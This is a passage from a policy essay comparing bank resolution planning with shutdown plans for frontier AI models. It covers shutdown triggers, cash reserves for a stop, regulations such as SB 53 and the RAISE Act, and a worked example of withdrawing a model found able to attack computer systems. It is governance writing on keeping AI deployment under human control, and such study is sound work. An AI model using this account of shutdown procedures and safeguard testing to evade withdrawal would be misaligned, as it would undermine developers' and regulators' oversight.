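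Reviewing a plan tests whether a developer can stop, but a developer could pass every drill and still refuse to use the plan when it mattered. Only a clear trigger or an outside order addresses that risk. In banking, some scholars hoped that writing a living will would work like an audit and push banks to simplify themselves. Zhang doubts this, arguing that bank governance is very hard to improve and that repeated filing costs a large bank little.

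The FDIC would drop the public part of its filings. AI developers should still publish a short summary, because their customers need it to prepare for a shutdown. It could give the title of the person who can order a shutdown, how much warning customers can expect, which older model would replace the current one, and the date of the last drill. It should leave out anything that would help someone get around the company's protections.

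### Money and ownership

A developer can't use a measure like a bank's capital ratio to decide when to stop a profitable model. It does need a financial trigger in its separate plan for running out of money, and British rules on solvent exit, which make small banks prepare to close while they can still pay everyone, are a good example to follow. That trigger should be separate from the one for stopping an unsafe model, so that having enough money never counts as evidence that a model is safe.

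Loss-absorbing capacity needs a different purpose. No reserve could pay for a catastrophe, but a reserve could pay for the stop, so that the company doesn't restart a dangerous model to meet its payroll. The amount is simple to estimate:

reserve = months the model may be offline × (monthly costs − monthly income that remains)

A developer with a good substitute needs a smaller reserve, because customers who accept an older model keep paying. This gives it a financial reason to find out which customers could switch. The developer may still prefer to spend the money on chips, so a regulator would probably have to require the reserve.

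The FDIC hurries to find a buyer because a failed bank quickly loses customers and value. In a 2025 speech, Hill cited IndyMac, whose customers withdrew almost $3 billion in the two weeks after it failed in 2008, even though the FDIC had set up a new institution to take over from it. The developer of a dangerous model wants customers to stop using it, and there is no harm if the model loses value in storage.

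A shutdown plan can move customers' work to another model. The first choice should usually be the developer's own older model because, under the displacement test, a pause can backfire if the work goes to a riskier rival. Some customers will switch to a rival anyway, and the plan shouldn't try to stop them.

### What developers already have to do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. It also places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial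 Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when its risks are unacceptable. The Act allows the European Commission to request these measures too.

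These rules already provide weaker versions of several features in the table, including public documents, regular updates and penalties. They cover the practical steps of stopping a model in much less detail. California doesn't require a developer to map who depends on a model or practise withdrawing one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI's incident response plan covers how staff rate an incident, whom they tell, how they investigate and contain it, and when they report it to the authorities. When the company accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. These conditions are a good basis for a trigger, since the September pause began when one of OpenAI's written assumptions failed. But the framework's section on incidents doesn't explain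 how OpenAI would withdraw a popular model or where the customers would go.

OpenAI is better prepared for the first minute of a shutdown, since its Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But stopping a research job is simpler than withdrawing a product, because far fewer people outside the company depend on the job.

People outside the companies cannot easily judge how well these arrangements work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relative transparency, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades put pressure on the lowest-rated companies, but a company can be open about a procedure it has never tried. Brundage and many co-authors (2026)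 write that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. A drill with an independent observer would provide some of the missing evidence.

### A worked example

The developer in the earlier example has $3 billion in cash, monthly costs of $1.1 billion and monthly income of $1 billion, of which $750 million comes from its best-selling model. On a Tuesday morning, testers find that this model can carry out serious attacks on well-protected computer systems with almost no human help. The company had released it on the written assumption that it couldn't.

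| When | What the developer does | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The testers call the duty officer named in the plan | Banking |
| First hour | The duty officer orders a 24-hour stop because a safety assumption has failed | Added |
| First hour | Engineers lock down every copy of the weights and pause training of the model's successor | Added |
| First hour | Staff use the dependency map to move customers to an older model | Banking, with a substitute in place of a new owner |
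| First day | The company opens its data room to officials and an outside evaluator | Banking, altered |
| First day | The evaluator repeats the test, and the company warns other developers | Added |
| First month | The company pays its bills from the reserve for stops | Banking, altered |
| First month | The board and the evaluator decide whether the model can return | Added |
| First month | The company revises its plan and publishes a short account | Banking, altered |

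The duty officer could be wrong. The model earns about $25 million a day, so a false alarm that the company clears up by Wednesday costs at most about that much, and less if customers keep paying for the older model. The shutdown is worth that cost if it has more than a 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing $1 trillion of harm. The company made this calculation when it decided how much power to give one person, so the officer doesn't have to make it on the day.

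The map lists 400 customers whose failure could endanger someone. In a drill that spring, the older model worked for 380 of them. The other 20 are hospitals that use the newer model to rank urgent cases, and the older one makes too many mistakes at this. The plan lets them keep a restricted version of the newer model for three days, for that task only and with staff watching, while they bring in people to do the work, which leaves some risk. Bank planners also have to keep critical functions running, but they never have to do it with the thing they are trying to shut down.

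On the first day, the company may have no clear legal duty to tell anyone. California's incident rules mostly cover harm, theft of weights and loss of control, and so far the testers have only discovered an ability. The plan therefore requires the company to call the government within 24 hours even if the law does not. It also requires the company to warn other developers, because their models may have the same ability and they are about to receive some of its customers. The company's lawyers approved the wording of that warning in advance to keep it from becoming an agreement about who will sell what.

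By the end of the month, customers who brought in 60 percent of the model's income have stayed with the older model. The company has lost $300 million in monthly income. It now takes in $700 million a month and spends $1.1 billion, a shortfall of $400 million that its cash could cover for seven and a half months. A six-month stop would need a reserve of $2.4 billion, which the company has. Without a substitute, the same stop would have needed $5.1 billion, more than the company has.

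The sales director wants the model back sooner because a rival is advertising to the customers who left, but the plan already sets the conditions for restarting it. The evaluator must repeat the original test with the new safeguards in place and try to defeat them, and the board can't overrule a failed result. The first fix fails this test. If later fixes also fail and the company's cash falls to $1.2 billion, enough for three more months, its separate financial plan begins. The first step in that plan is to ask for a legal order keeping the model offline, before any creditor has a say in what happens to the weights.
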